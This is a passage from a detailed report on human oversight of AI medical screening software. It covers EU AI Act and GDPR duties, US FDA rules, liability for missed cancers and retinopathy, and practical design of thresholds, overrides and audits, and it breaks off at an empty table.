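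The dispute continues because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a separate plan to revise device law, would move medical devices to Section B. The German Medical Association (2026) wants legislators to drop that change, or else to write both the high-risk requirements and Article 26 of the AI Act into the MDR. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, explains that the move would have transferred the AI Act's requirements into the MDR's safety and performance requirements, which bind manufacturers. The doctors have a good point, because Article 26 binds hospitals, and a transfer limited to product requirements would drop the hospital's duty to appoint competent overseers.

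Two provisions of the Omnibus could weaken the rules even if devices stay in Section A. One lets the Commission limit specific duties where device law already protects people at least as well. These include the duties in Article 14, on human oversight, but not those in Article 26. The Commission may not lower the overall level of protection, and device law has no close equivalent of Article 14, so large cuts to the Article 14 duties would be hard to justify.

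The other is the exemption for older products. If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a model before 2 August 2028, the high-risk rules will not apply to any unit of that model until its design changes significantly. A private clinic could therefore buy an unchanged retinal screening product in 2031 and have none of the duties in Article 26. The exemption ends in August 2030 for products intended for public authorities, which probably include many used in national screening programmes. Manufacturers who update their software often may lose the exemption sooner, which gives them a reason to put off major improvements.

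Until then, the Act mainly requires hospitals that use screening software to support their staff's "AI literacy", meaning staff members' understanding of the systems they use. The Omnibus softened this duty too, so hospitals must take measures to develop literacy but need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text after the Omnibus, which did not change it. The article lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column shows how they apply to screening.

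| The overseer must be able to | What that could mean in screening |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know its sensitivity and the images on which it does badly, and notice when its results shift |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Know that readers sometimes drop a correct suspicion because the AI did not share it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that most flags are wrong when a disease is rare, and that "low risk" does not mean healthy |
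| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Dismiss a flag, or refer someone without one |
| Interrupt the system safely | Switch the software off and return to ordinary reading |

A radiologist who receives a flag can do everything in the fourth row. Under autonomous rule-out, no one is present to disregard a particular "low risk" result, although a programme manager could still change the threshold or switch off the software. No court has interpreted Article 14 for medical screening, so it is open to argument whether the article permits this.

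The wording of Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives some support to the view that people can oversee a screening system without approving each output. The article requires effective oversight while the system is in use, but it requires case-by-case approval only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It contains no similar rule for medicine.

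On the other side, Article 14 refers to a person's ability to override the output "in any particular situation". That ability is of little use if the person never learns that the situation has arisen. Overseers must also be able to detect unexpected performance, and they can hardly detect missed cases unless someone examines a sample of unflagged people or follows them up. The more natural reading is probably that rule-out is lawful if, but only if, the programme monitors the people it clears.

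The power to stop the software also depends on having enough people to read the images without it. When a coding error kept images from the AI in the GEMINI study, human readers were already reading every mammogram. A programme that had cut its radiologists in line with the AI's savings could stop the software and be left without enough radiologists to read the images.

The AI Act requires the manufacturer to make overseers aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this division of responsibility, arguing that it neglects design and context as causes of over-reliance. Evidence from breast screening supports the criticism, because what radiologists see before forming an opinion seems to affect their judgement. A hospital can change what they see first by altering its workflow, which would be a much stronger remedy than a warning in the manual.

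### What the hospital must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the "deployer", the organisation that uses a high-risk system under its own authority. In screening, this will usually be a hospital, a clinic or the screening programme. The deployer must follow the manufacturer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. As far as it controls the input data, it must also ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. For a retinal programme, this would include the quality of its photographs.

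Article 26 of the Act lets the clinic choose the overseer and does not require that person to be in the room with the patient. The clinic in the diabetes example could name the nurse, who has authority to refer but usually cannot check a reading of the retina. It could instead name an eye specialist who reviews the programme's results every month. The specialist would be more competent to judge the software and could also examine a sample of cleared images, but too late to change the advice those patients had already received.

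The hospital must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that even correct use creates a risk, it must tell the manufacturer and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. But Article 26 ties monitoring to the manufacturer's instructions. If these cover only the number of flags and the results of follow-up examinations, the article does not clearly require the hospital to look for missed disease, and a hospital that does not look is unlikely to find a reason to suspend the system.

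Hospitals must keep the logs they control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months. A cancer that the software missed may not cause symptoms for two years, and in Britain the next screen comes after three. If an EU programme with a similar interval deleted its logs after six months, it could not later establish what score the software had given a woman or which version had produced it. For screening, the retention period should arguably cover at least one full screening round, plus the time it takes to investigate a case.

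Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, but only if the system is on the Annex III list. That list includes the triage of emergency patients but not ordinary screening software, which is high-risk because it is a medical device. The right to an explanation of a decision, in Article 86, also applies only to systems on that list. A woman whose mammogram no human read would therefore have to rely on data protection law, national patients' rights or the programme's own policy to find out.

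When someone uses a skin app at home, there is no deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. The manufacturer of a high-risk app must still design it for human oversight, but only the user is available to provide that oversight.

### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Until 2023, a company that supplied only a score could argue that somebody else made the decision.

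SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold the scores to banks. After a bank refused a loan to a person known in court as OQ, the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. SCHUFA argued that it only helped prepare the bank's decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the court had to decide whether the score was itself a decision.

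Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the difficult question was whether a score counts as a "decision", since nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced it automatically or that granting credit falls within Article 22. The Court relied on the German court's account of how the banks used the scores. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the central finding, that a poor score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's act counted as a decision, people would lose the protection of Article 22, because SCHUFA could say it had merely prepared a decision that it had in effect made. A score is therefore an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter, refuse or end a contract.

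No court appears to have applied this reasoning to medical screening, so what follows is argument, not settled law. The obvious comparison is between a bank that follows a credit score and a clinic that follows a screening result.

| AI output | How often the outcome follows it | Position if SCHUFA's reasoning applies |
|---|---|---|
| Alert to a radiologist in PRAIM | Radiologists accepted fewer than half | Probably a human decision |
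| Flag from the AI alone in ScreenTrustCAD | Radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women | Almost certainly a human decision |
| Clear result from an eye test in a family practice | Presumably in almost all cases | Arguably an automated decision |
| Low-risk result under autonomous rule-out | Always | The best candidate for an automated decision |

A flag that leads automatically to an appointment might also qualify as an automated decision. But the flag mainly leads to a specialist examining the patient, and a court could well see the diagnosis that follows as the significant decision. The SCHUFA ruling fits non-referral better. In the family practice, the nurse is formally free to refer an unflagged patient, just as the bank was formally free to lend to OQ. If she almost never does so, her presence may not be enough to make the decision human.

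The weak point is the requirement of a significant effect. EU data protection authorities cite decisions that affect access to health services as an example. A programme could reply that it refused the woman nothing, since she was screened and got a normal result, as most people do. In the earlier example, that result is correct and harmless for the 8,910 healthy people who were not flagged. It may be very serious for the 10 people whose disease was missed, but nobody can tell at the time which 10 they are. A court would have to decide whether to judge the effect by what happens to most people or by how the decision can affect some of them.

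If Article 22 did apply, the programme would need suitable safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, because the software uses health data. One likely safeguard is a right to have a person review the result. A programme could still use autonomous rule-out, but it could no longer introduce it simply as a change in how it organises its readers.

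### The British test

The United Kingdom has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

The British test is based on what the human contributed, and the SCHUFA test on how strongly the outcome depended on the score. They should usually give the same result. A radiologist who reads a mammogram and then rejects an alert is meaningfully involved, and nobody is involved when the software clears an unread image. The nurse is again the difficult case. She meets the patient and passes on the result, but if she cannot assess the photograph and has no other information, it is hard to say what she contributed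 to the decision. She would contribute more if she asked about symptoms and acted on the answers.

The British reform loosened the general rules on automated decisions but kept tighter limits on those based on health data. A significant decision based on such data still needs explicit consent, or a basis in contract or law together with a substantial public interest. What counts as a "significant" effect therefore remains uncertain in both systems.

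### Software that escapes device regulation in the United States

American law has an exemption for software that helps doctors decide. Congress created it in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains its interpretation in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January. The software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four statutory conditions:

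1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a device such as an electrocardiograph.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

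Software that reads mammograms or retinal photographs fails the first condition. The heart software in the EAGLE trial also fails it, because an electrocardiogram is a signal. Having specialists review every output would not change this, because software must meet all the conditions and the first concerns only what the software analyses. So most of the systems in the earlier sections count as devices in the United States.

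The fourth condition matters for software that works from records or questionnaires. Suppose a program recommends a lung scan because the patient is 62 and has smoked a pack a day for 30 years, and cites the screening guideline. The doctor can check the age, the smoking history and the guideline without trusting the program. If another program searches hundreds of entries in the patient's record and reports only a high risk of lung cancer, it would probably be a device, because the doctor cannot reconstruct the reason for the result and must either trust or ignore it.

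The condition requires that the doctor be able to review the basis for a recommendation, whether or not they do. The first program therefore does not become a device if a doctor accepts every recommendation without review. This makes sense as a rule about products, since a manufacturer cannot control every user, but it does not ensure that anyone oversees the recommendations in practice.

Because the third condition refers to health professionals, software that advises patients directly cannot use the exemption. The FDA says its existing digital health policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. It does not extend the fourth condition to patients and caregivers or specify what a watch wearer, for example, should be able to understand before relying on a notification or the lack of one.

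### Two intended-use statements

If software is a medical device, the wording of the manufacturer's authorised purpose largely determines whether a human has to look. The American wording differs on this point between IDx-DR, the retinal software from the earlier example, and Transpara, the mammography software in the Spanish AITIC trial.

| | IDx-DR | Transpara |
|---|---|---|
| Intended user | Health care providers | Physicians who interpret mammograms |
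| Function | To "automatically detect" more than mild diabetic retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | A "concurrent reading aid" that marks and scores suspicious areas |
| Specialist's reading of the image | Not needed for a result | Assumed in every case |
| Decisions about the patient | The result determines whether to refer | The software's analysis must not be the only basis |

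IDx-DR's authorised use does not require the provider to know how to read a retina, but Transpara's assumes a physician who can read the mammogram without assistance. Transpara may be accurate enough to clear some images, as AITIC suggests, but a hospital that left low-risk mammograms unread would be using it outside its authorised purpose. In the EU, a hospital that changes a device's intended purpose can take on the manufacturer's legal obligations under the MDR, which would matter a great deal if the software missed a cancer.

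### What medical associations want

Professional bodies generally ask for more human involvement than the law does. In October 2025, the World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted a statement on artificial and augmented intelligence. It supports keeping a physician "in the loop" and responsible for the clinical decision. The statement is not law, but courts and regulators may consult such statements when judging what a careful doctor would do.

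Applied strictly, this principle would rule out sending patients home on the software's result alone, even where the alternative is no screening. It also provides little guidance on people the software doesn't flag, who may never see a physician.

The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for the systems' failures and misdiagnoses, and carry insurance for them. This seems fair where the product is meant to give an answer that the user cannot check. A clinic can write these terms into its purchase contract without waiting for a court or legislature.

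### A missed case

The AI Act provides for fines but gives an injured patient no claim for damages. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive but later withdrew it. Claims against doctors and hospitals therefore depend mainly on national negligence law, which differs between countries but usually makes people liable if they fell below a reasonable standard of care and thereby caused the injury.

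Suppose the software clears the woman with diabetes, and a year later she has lost part of her sight to a disease that was visible in the original photographs.

She would have difficulty suing the nurse or family doctor. Neither could check the reading, and relying on an authorised product within its intended use is likely to be reasonable. Her claim would be much stronger if she had mentioned blurred vision and they had reassured her because of the software's result, since a careful professional would have acted on the symptom whatever the result.

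The clinic is more exposed to liability. The patient's lawyers could ask whether it used the right camera, excluded patients for whom the software was not intended, trained the nurse, told patients that a clear result can be wrong, and noticed earlier misses. Once the duties in Article 26 apply, a court could also treat them as evidence of what a careful clinic does.

The manufacturer will point to the declared accuracy. In the trial behind its American authorisation, IDx-DR missed about one in eight people with more than mild retinopathy, so a single miss can be expected even when the product works as described. The woman would need evidence of more than her own missed case, for example that the version in use performed worse than promised or regularly failed on photographs like hers. She would also have to show that earlier treatment would have saved some of her sight.

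It is quite possible that everyone met their obligations and she has no claim. Ordinary screening tests also miss disease without anyone being negligent. But when a radiologist read each image, a patient could ask whether a competent colleague would have seen the cancer. If nobody has read the image, she has to question the software or the decision to rely on it instead.

### A correct flag that a doctor dismissed

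Suppose a radiologist reads a mammogram as normal, the software displays an alert marking a suspicious area, and the radiologist rejects the alert. A year later the woman has cancer in that spot.

| | Missed case | Dismissed flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Hard to blame, unless there was a symptom or other warning | An identifiable person made a recorded decision |
| Hospital | Choice of software, training, monitoring and information for patients | Often answers for its employee, and for workload and poor procedures |
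| Manufacturer | Possible claim, if the software performed worse than it should | Hard to blame, because the software was right |

A radiologist who dismisses a correct AI alert may still have acted reasonably. The legal test is what a competent radiologist would have done with the information available, and competent radiologists reject most alerts of some kinds. In the London study of Google's AI, readers rightly overruled about 25 false recalls for every correct recall they dismissed. But only the wrong dismissals could lead to a lawsuit over a missed cancer, and in court each would look like a case where the AI flagged the tumour and the doctor ignored it.

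The manufacturer may also be liable. A patient could argue that the software produced too many false alarms for users to reasonably take each one seriously, or that it marked several places, making the right one hard to pick out. Either argument would be a claim about the product's design, which would be harder to prove than a wrong result.

### What mock jurors think

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested how laypeople in the United States judge such cases in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Participants read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The descriptions differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and, if so, whether the AI had found the abnormality.

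In the brain bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient when the AI had detected the bleed, compared with 50% when it had also missed the bleed and about 56% when no AI was used. In the lung cancer case, too, more sided with the patient when the AI had detected the cancer than when it had missed it. The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so the change in blame came from the AI's result.

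Participants blamed the radiologist less when they learned how often the AI was wrong. That information corrects for hindsight bias, because people who know that most flags are false alarms can see why a radiologist might dismiss one. A hospital that has measured how often its software's flags are false alarms would be better able to defend its doctors.

An earlier experiment had broadly similar results. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had about 2,000 American adults judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a drug dose. Doctors who accepted advice to give standard care were blamed less than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce blame.

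The participants read short descriptions online, without hearing expert witnesses, deliberating with other jurors or seeing a real patient. In most of Europe, judges decide such cases without a jury. The findings may matter more for what doctors expect than for what courts do. If radiologists believe that dismissing an AI flag will count against them in court, they can protect themselves by recalling more women, which would also mean more false alarms. The same fear gives them no reason to look harder at an image the AI cleared, since participants were no more inclined to blame a radiologist for missing a bleed when the AI also missed it than when there was no AI.

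### The new EU rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes claims against manufacturers easier. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that day to pass national laws implementing it. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Under the old directive of 1985, lawyers disagreed about whether software supplied on its own counted as a product.

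An injured person has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects caused by updates they control.

The new directive could help the woman with diabetes most by making her claim easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if her claim is plausible, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. She would no longer need to explain how the software reached its result.

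She still has to show that the software was probably defective, and one false negative may not be enough when its declared sensitivity is 87%. Evidence of a pattern would help, such as a high rate of missed disease in photographs from one type of camera. The manufacturer may not have that evidence unless clinics have followed up the people the software cleared.

The directive also does not make the hospital strictly liable for its medical services, and national law continues to govern liability for them. The 1985 rules still apply to software that went on the market before the cut-off and has not changed substantially since, even if it misses a disease in 2028.

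## How can a screening programme make oversight work and show that it does?

European law will require hospitals to assign competent people to oversee screening AI, but it leaves most of the practical choices to the hospitals. A programme has to decide where to set the threshold, what readers see before they give an opinion, what happens after the software flags a case, and who may switch it off. The evidence is reasonably good for the first choice and gets weaker with each later one.

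### Setting the threshold

Two programmes can get opposite results from AI partly because they set it differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled six studies that compared recall with and without AI. The effect ranged from 21% fewer recalls in an American practice to 13% more in a Spanish programme. The review attributes the difference to the threshold and to how readers settle disagreements, and it treats the workload saving as something the operator chooses.

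Developers supply a default threshold, which sets a balance between missed cancers and false alarms. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, one product found cancer in 282 of 318 affected breasts at the developer's recommended threshold. At a lower threshold, where its specificity matched that of the average human reader, it found 293. A programme that kept the default would have missed 11 more cancers in exchange for fewer false alarms, perhaps without anyone having discussed that trade-off.

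A useful way to discuss the recall rate is to ask how many extra recalls one more detected cancer is worth. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* estimates the trade-off for Dutch radiologists, who judged 2.26% of mammograms abnormal. If that share fell by one percentage point, they would find 0.65 fewer cancers per 1,000 women, or one fewer for every 15 recalls avoided. If it rose by one point, they would find at most 0.29 more per 1,000, or at most one for every 34 additional recalls. These figures describe human readers, but a programme can plot detected cancers against recalls for its software in the same way.

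Setting an AI's threshold by a statistical rule can hide the trade-off between missed cancers and false flags. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, simulated AI screening with 22,673 Swiss mammograms and picked the threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Because cancer was so rare in the data, this method treats one missed cancer as equal to about 173 false flags. Some programmes might accept that weighting, but they should know they are using it.

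The Swiss study also shows why one threshold may not suit a whole programme. The software gave much lower scores to images from the Philips machines.

| Machine | Flagged, one threshold for all | Cancers flagged | Flagged, own threshold | Cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 60 of 62 | 12.9% | 58 of 62 |
| GE | 22.7% | 18 of 20 | 17.2% | 18 of 20 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 21 of 33 | 8.4% | 25 of 33 |

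Separate thresholds cut the total number of flags by almost a third. Of the cancers that ordinary screening had found, the software flagged four more on the Philips machines and two fewer on the Siemens machines. It still missed 8 of the 33 cancers on the Philips machines, and Blum and colleagues raise the possibility of withdrawing AI from some machines. The researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, so results in practice would probably be somewhat worse.

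A programme can catch such problems by running the software silently before it affects anyone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a silent run of Google's AI at two London screening services. The researchers first set the AI's threshold using mammograms about eight years old. After two weeks, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The researchers had wanted the AI's recall rates to be within two percentage points of the human reader's. After they changed the threshold, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, with the rate at the second service still far from the target.

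Autonomous rule-out needs its own threshold, below which nobody reads the image. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* looks for a threshold that causes no extra missed cancers overall, assuming that radiologists with fewer images to read will find more of the cancers in them. The software can remove about 36% of examinations if radiologists find 30% of the cancers they would otherwise have missed in the remaining images, and about 53% if they find 70%. The programme has to guess that detection percentage in advance, and the guess largely determines how many examinations nobody will read.

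Who should decide how many extra false alarms to accept for each extra case found is a matter of opinion. According to *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence*, the UK's screening advisers weigh benefits and harms to the women screened and put particular emphasis on specificity. A national body of this kind seems a better choice than the developer or the specialist clinic, since the clinic sees every false alarm but none of the missed cases. Whoever decides should write down the ratio they accept, and each site can then find the threshold that achieves that ratio.

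### What readers see, and when

In PRAIM, radiologists gave their opinion before an alert appeared, and there are good reasons to copy that. The best evidence for doing so comes from experiments in which readers could see the AI's answer from the start. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, readers often made errors by following a fictitious AI's wrong answers. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the AI was right about the first 10 mammograms, to earn the readers' trust, and wrong about 12 of the next 40.

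*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar test with brain scans. Without AI, inexperienced readers rated healthy vessels as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. When the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, they did so in only 7 of 30. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both without AI and with the false mark.

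Neither experiment tested whether reading first would have protected the juniors, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* cautions that direct evidence on such biases in breast imaging is limited. The case for reading first is therefore a sensible inference, which a programme could test by randomly assigning the reading order to different clinic days. Reading first also creates a record of every later change of mind, provided the software locks the first opinion before it reveals the AI's result. It cannot help where the AI decides whether anyone reads the image at all.

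The display should show when a mark came from software. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers saw the first reader's marks as plain boxes, and for a random half of the cases they learned whether a person or the AI had drawn them. They corrected a first reader's mistake in 19.1% of cases when they knew and 13.6% when they did not. Labelling the marks costs nothing, but the size of the effect is uncertain because there were only four second readers and one author works for the software's maker.

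Raw scores need more care because their meaning can depend on the machine. In the Swiss study, the median score for a cancer was 75 on the Siemens machines and 28 on the Philips machines. A radiologist who had learned on one machine that 28 was reassuringly low could dismiss a typical cancer on the other. The display would probably be safer if it showed how often images with that score, from that machine, had turned out to be cancer, though programmes would need several years of their own data to calculate this.

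### Time for review

AI that replaces a reader also creates disagreements that people must settle. Warren and colleagues found that replacing the second reader roughly halved the number of ordinary readings at two London centres. But at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. At the other, which already reviewed every proposed recall, they rose from 2,558 to 3,125. A manager who counted all the freed reading time as saved would leave arbitrators too little time to settle disagreements between the AI and the human reader.

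How long a careful review should take is still a matter of judgement. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people are poor at monitoring passively for long periods, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting AI output quickly. Both problems are reasons for short sessions and protected arbitration time, but no particular number of minutes has been proven.

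### Overrides and the reasons for them

A radiologist should be able to dismiss a flag, and whoever sees an unflagged patient should be able to refer her. Neither decision should take more effort than agreeing with the AI, though this is more a widely shared opinion than a research finding. To keep the effort low, a programme should probably ask people only to tick reasons on a short list rather than write an explanation, and radiologists who agree with the AI should have to tick something too.

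In the London study, when readers wrongly overruled the AI and had earlier mammograms to compare, they said in about two-thirds of cases that the earlier images had affected their decision. This suggests including "no change since the last screen" in the list of reasons, so that a programme could check how often it was a bad reason.

Readers' confidence that the AI is wrong cannot replace that check. They were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the cases where they wrongly dismissed a cancer, compared with 48% of all the cases they arbitrated. Most of the dismissed cancers were found only later, so a programme needs to keep each override record linked to the patient for at least one full screening round.

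### Following a referral to a diagnosis

Screening programmes should track referrals because poor attendance at follow-up can lose several times as many cases as the software misses. If a programme closes the file when it sends the referral letter, its records won't show those losses. It should keep each flag open until the patient has a diagnosis, an all-clear from the confirming test, or a recorded refusal, and it should name a person responsible for following up on open flags.

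The eye-screening trials support quick results and reminders, but they did not test tracking itself, so this recommendation is a fairly safe opinion. It may also be harder to carry out than it sounds. When the Google study's researchers interviewed nine NHS breast screening services, eight still relied on paper to move cases between steps. Staff valued the paper as a check that women got the right result. The national computer system could not automatically record the AI's results.

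### Who can stop the software

Gaube and colleagues give the fullest account of who should have which powers. Their framework, which came out of a 2025 research seminar, treats oversight as a job separate from the medical task, with its own staff, tools and rules. In each layer of oversight, people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. The framework's radiology example is software that looks for bleeding on head scans.

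| Layer | Who watches | What they look at | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reporting the scan | The AI's marks and scores for this patient | Ignore or override them, or ask for a second opinion |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists and clinical safety staff | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports | Restrict, recalibrate or suspend the software |
| Compliance | Compliance officers and regulators | Audit findings and reports of harm | Order retraining or withdraw approval |

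Suppose the software misses a bleed. The radiologist sees it, corrects the report and tells the safety officer, who notices that similar misses have been accumulating. A governance committee can then limit the software to certain patients, or the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected use and inform the vendor.

The radiology example usefully gives the power to suspend the software to people who see many cases and can act within days. But it spreads that power over several groups, and each might leave the problem to another. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk between two official overseers when they applied their template to hiring software. A screening programme would do better to name one person, and a deputy, who can stop the software without waiting for a meeting. The radiology example is only an illustration, and it includes no data on whether hospitals organised this way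 harm fewer patients.

It also transfers imperfectly to screening. In the example, a radiologist reads every scan, so a bleed the AI misses has a fair chance of being caught at once. Under autonomous rule-out, people the AI does not flag get no real-time human review. Safety staff would still receive alert rates and override records, but overrides occur only in cases that somebody read, so staff could monitor these data for years and learn very little about misses.

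### Testing the overseers

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether oversight meets legal duties such as those in Article 14. An auditor can use a checklist to establish whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Or, in an experiment, researchers can give overseers a set of outputs, some of them wrong, and measure how many errors the overseers detect and whether they correct them properly.

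A checklist takes little effort and can reveal that a system has no stop button. But every radiologist in the Dratsch experiment could have passed the item about training and still made errors by following the fictitious AI's wrong advice. Langer and colleagues also worry that without concrete standards, an organisation could justify almost any oversight arrangement after the fact.

Experiments measure whether readers notice errors, but they need people who know how to design them, and their results may not carry over to another clinic. It is also unclear how often to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, with an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. For screening, I think that puts the experiment too late, because the doubt is always about whether readers notice errors, and no checklist can show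 that.

A test of whether readers catch the AI's errors should include plenty of correct outputs, or a reader could score full marks by overriding everything. It also needs enough errors to estimate the detection rate precisely. A reader who catches 16 out of 20 errors has a detection rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. That is too wide to rank individual readers, so a programme should pool results across its team and use them to improve the display, the workload or the training.

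### Planting known errors

Readers may concentrate harder when they know they are being tested. A programme can avoid this by planting cases with known answers among the day's real ones. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure of this type for checking AI judgement in science. Somebody establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, introduces a single known error, and compares an ordinary review with an explicit audit. The paper's main case comes from organic chemistry, and it states that use in patient care would first need validation with clinical cases.

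It would be unethical to falsify the AI's result for a real patient to test whether a radiologist notices. A false "normal" tag on a woman's mammogram, for example, could cause a missed cancer. Planted test cases must be old examinations with known outcomes, under invented identities, and the computer system must stop them from generating letters or appointments. Readers should know that the programme plants cases, but not which ones, and should learn the answer soon afterwards.

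Programmes can also plant only so many cases. A team that reads 10,000 mammograms will see roughly 60 cancers. Adding 50 planted ones would nearly double that number, and radiologists seem to read differently when cancer is more common. Every planted case also takes reading time away from real patients. Planting a few each month and pooling the results over a year would distort the work less, but the results would take longer. These limits are common sense, and programmes would need ethical approval and local rules before planting any cases.

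### How many unflagged people to audit

A programme can test its readers with planted cases. To learn how often the software misses disease, the programme also has to examine some of the people the software clears.

Suppose a programme gives the reference standard to *n* randomly chosen unflagged people and finds no disease. The miss rate, *r*, which is the share of unflagged people who have the disease, could still be above zero. The chance that all *n* people are clear is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, or close to e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is therefore about 3/*n*, so the programme needs about 3,000 clear audits to show that the software misses disease in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the people it clears.

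Even good software would usually fail this test. If the true rate of missed cases were 0.5 per 1,000 people, an audit of 3,000 people would find at least one 78% of the time. The programme would then need a larger sample to make the same claim.

| Missed cases the audit finds | People needed to show a rate below 1 per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,750 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |

A rate of 1 missed case per 1,000 people cleared would be more reassuring for a common disease than for a rare one. In the 10,000-person example, where 1% of people are ill, it would mean about 9 misses among the 8,920 people cleared, or 9% of all cases. If only 6 in 1,000 had the disease, as in much breast screening, the same rate would mean missing nearly one case in six.

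For diabetic retinopathy, such an audit is feasible where specialists are available, because an eye examination does little harm. For breast cancer, it is much harder to justify. Biopsies on 3,000 healthy women would be out of the question, and if MRI gave false positives in 2% of them, 60 would still be sent for further tests. Many women would decline the scan, as most of those invited to ScreenTrustMRI did, so the sample would no longer be random. A radiologist could reread a sample of cleared mammograms without involving the women, but would miss any cancer that a radiologist can't see on a mammogram.

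Checking each patient group separately requires more cases. A separate guarantee for each of five groups would take 15,000 clear audits. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimates that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group, which it equates to 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. But at the study's rate of about 7.6 such cancers per 1,000 women, each group would need 20,000 examinations or more. The study's two-month silent run was far too small to test fairness.

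### What waiting for the registry costs

Breast screening programmes therefore rely mainly on cancer registries. They match the women they cleared against later diagnoses, which covers all of these women without extra tests.

Finding missed cancers through follow-up takes time. Blum and colleagues linked their mammograms to a regional registry with one year of follow-up and found only 15 interval cancers. Longer follow-up, such as the 39 months in the British studies of Google's AI, finds more. Suppose a programme clears 100,000 women a year and a software update causes 0.5 extra misses per 1,000. The programme would miss 50 more cancers a year, or about 160 more if it waited 39 months for the full figures.

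Registry data can also be incomplete. The Google researchers found gaps in the local records of interval cancers and had to add known cases to match each service's reported rate. They also excluded women who had no later screen confirming they were healthy, and acknowledge that this may have removed some underserved women from the sample. A programme could therefore undercount the cases it misses among the people it already serves worst.

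In the meantime, the programme can monitor the share of people flagged. If a machine takes 1,000 images a week and the AI normally flags 50, the number will usually vary by chance between about 36 and 64, so a jump to 100 would stand out immediately. This check would have caught the initial threshold problem in London. It would not catch software that kept flagging 50 women but chose the wrong ones. The programme could catch some of these errors by testing every new software version on a fixed set of old mammograms with known cancers before using it, though testing on old images cannot detect a problem with a new machine.

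### A synthesis: what to publish, and when to suspend

The following proposal combines the evidence and arguments above. It is not an established standard, and its numbers are examples that each programme would have to adapt.

| Figure | How to report it | How often |
|---|---|---|
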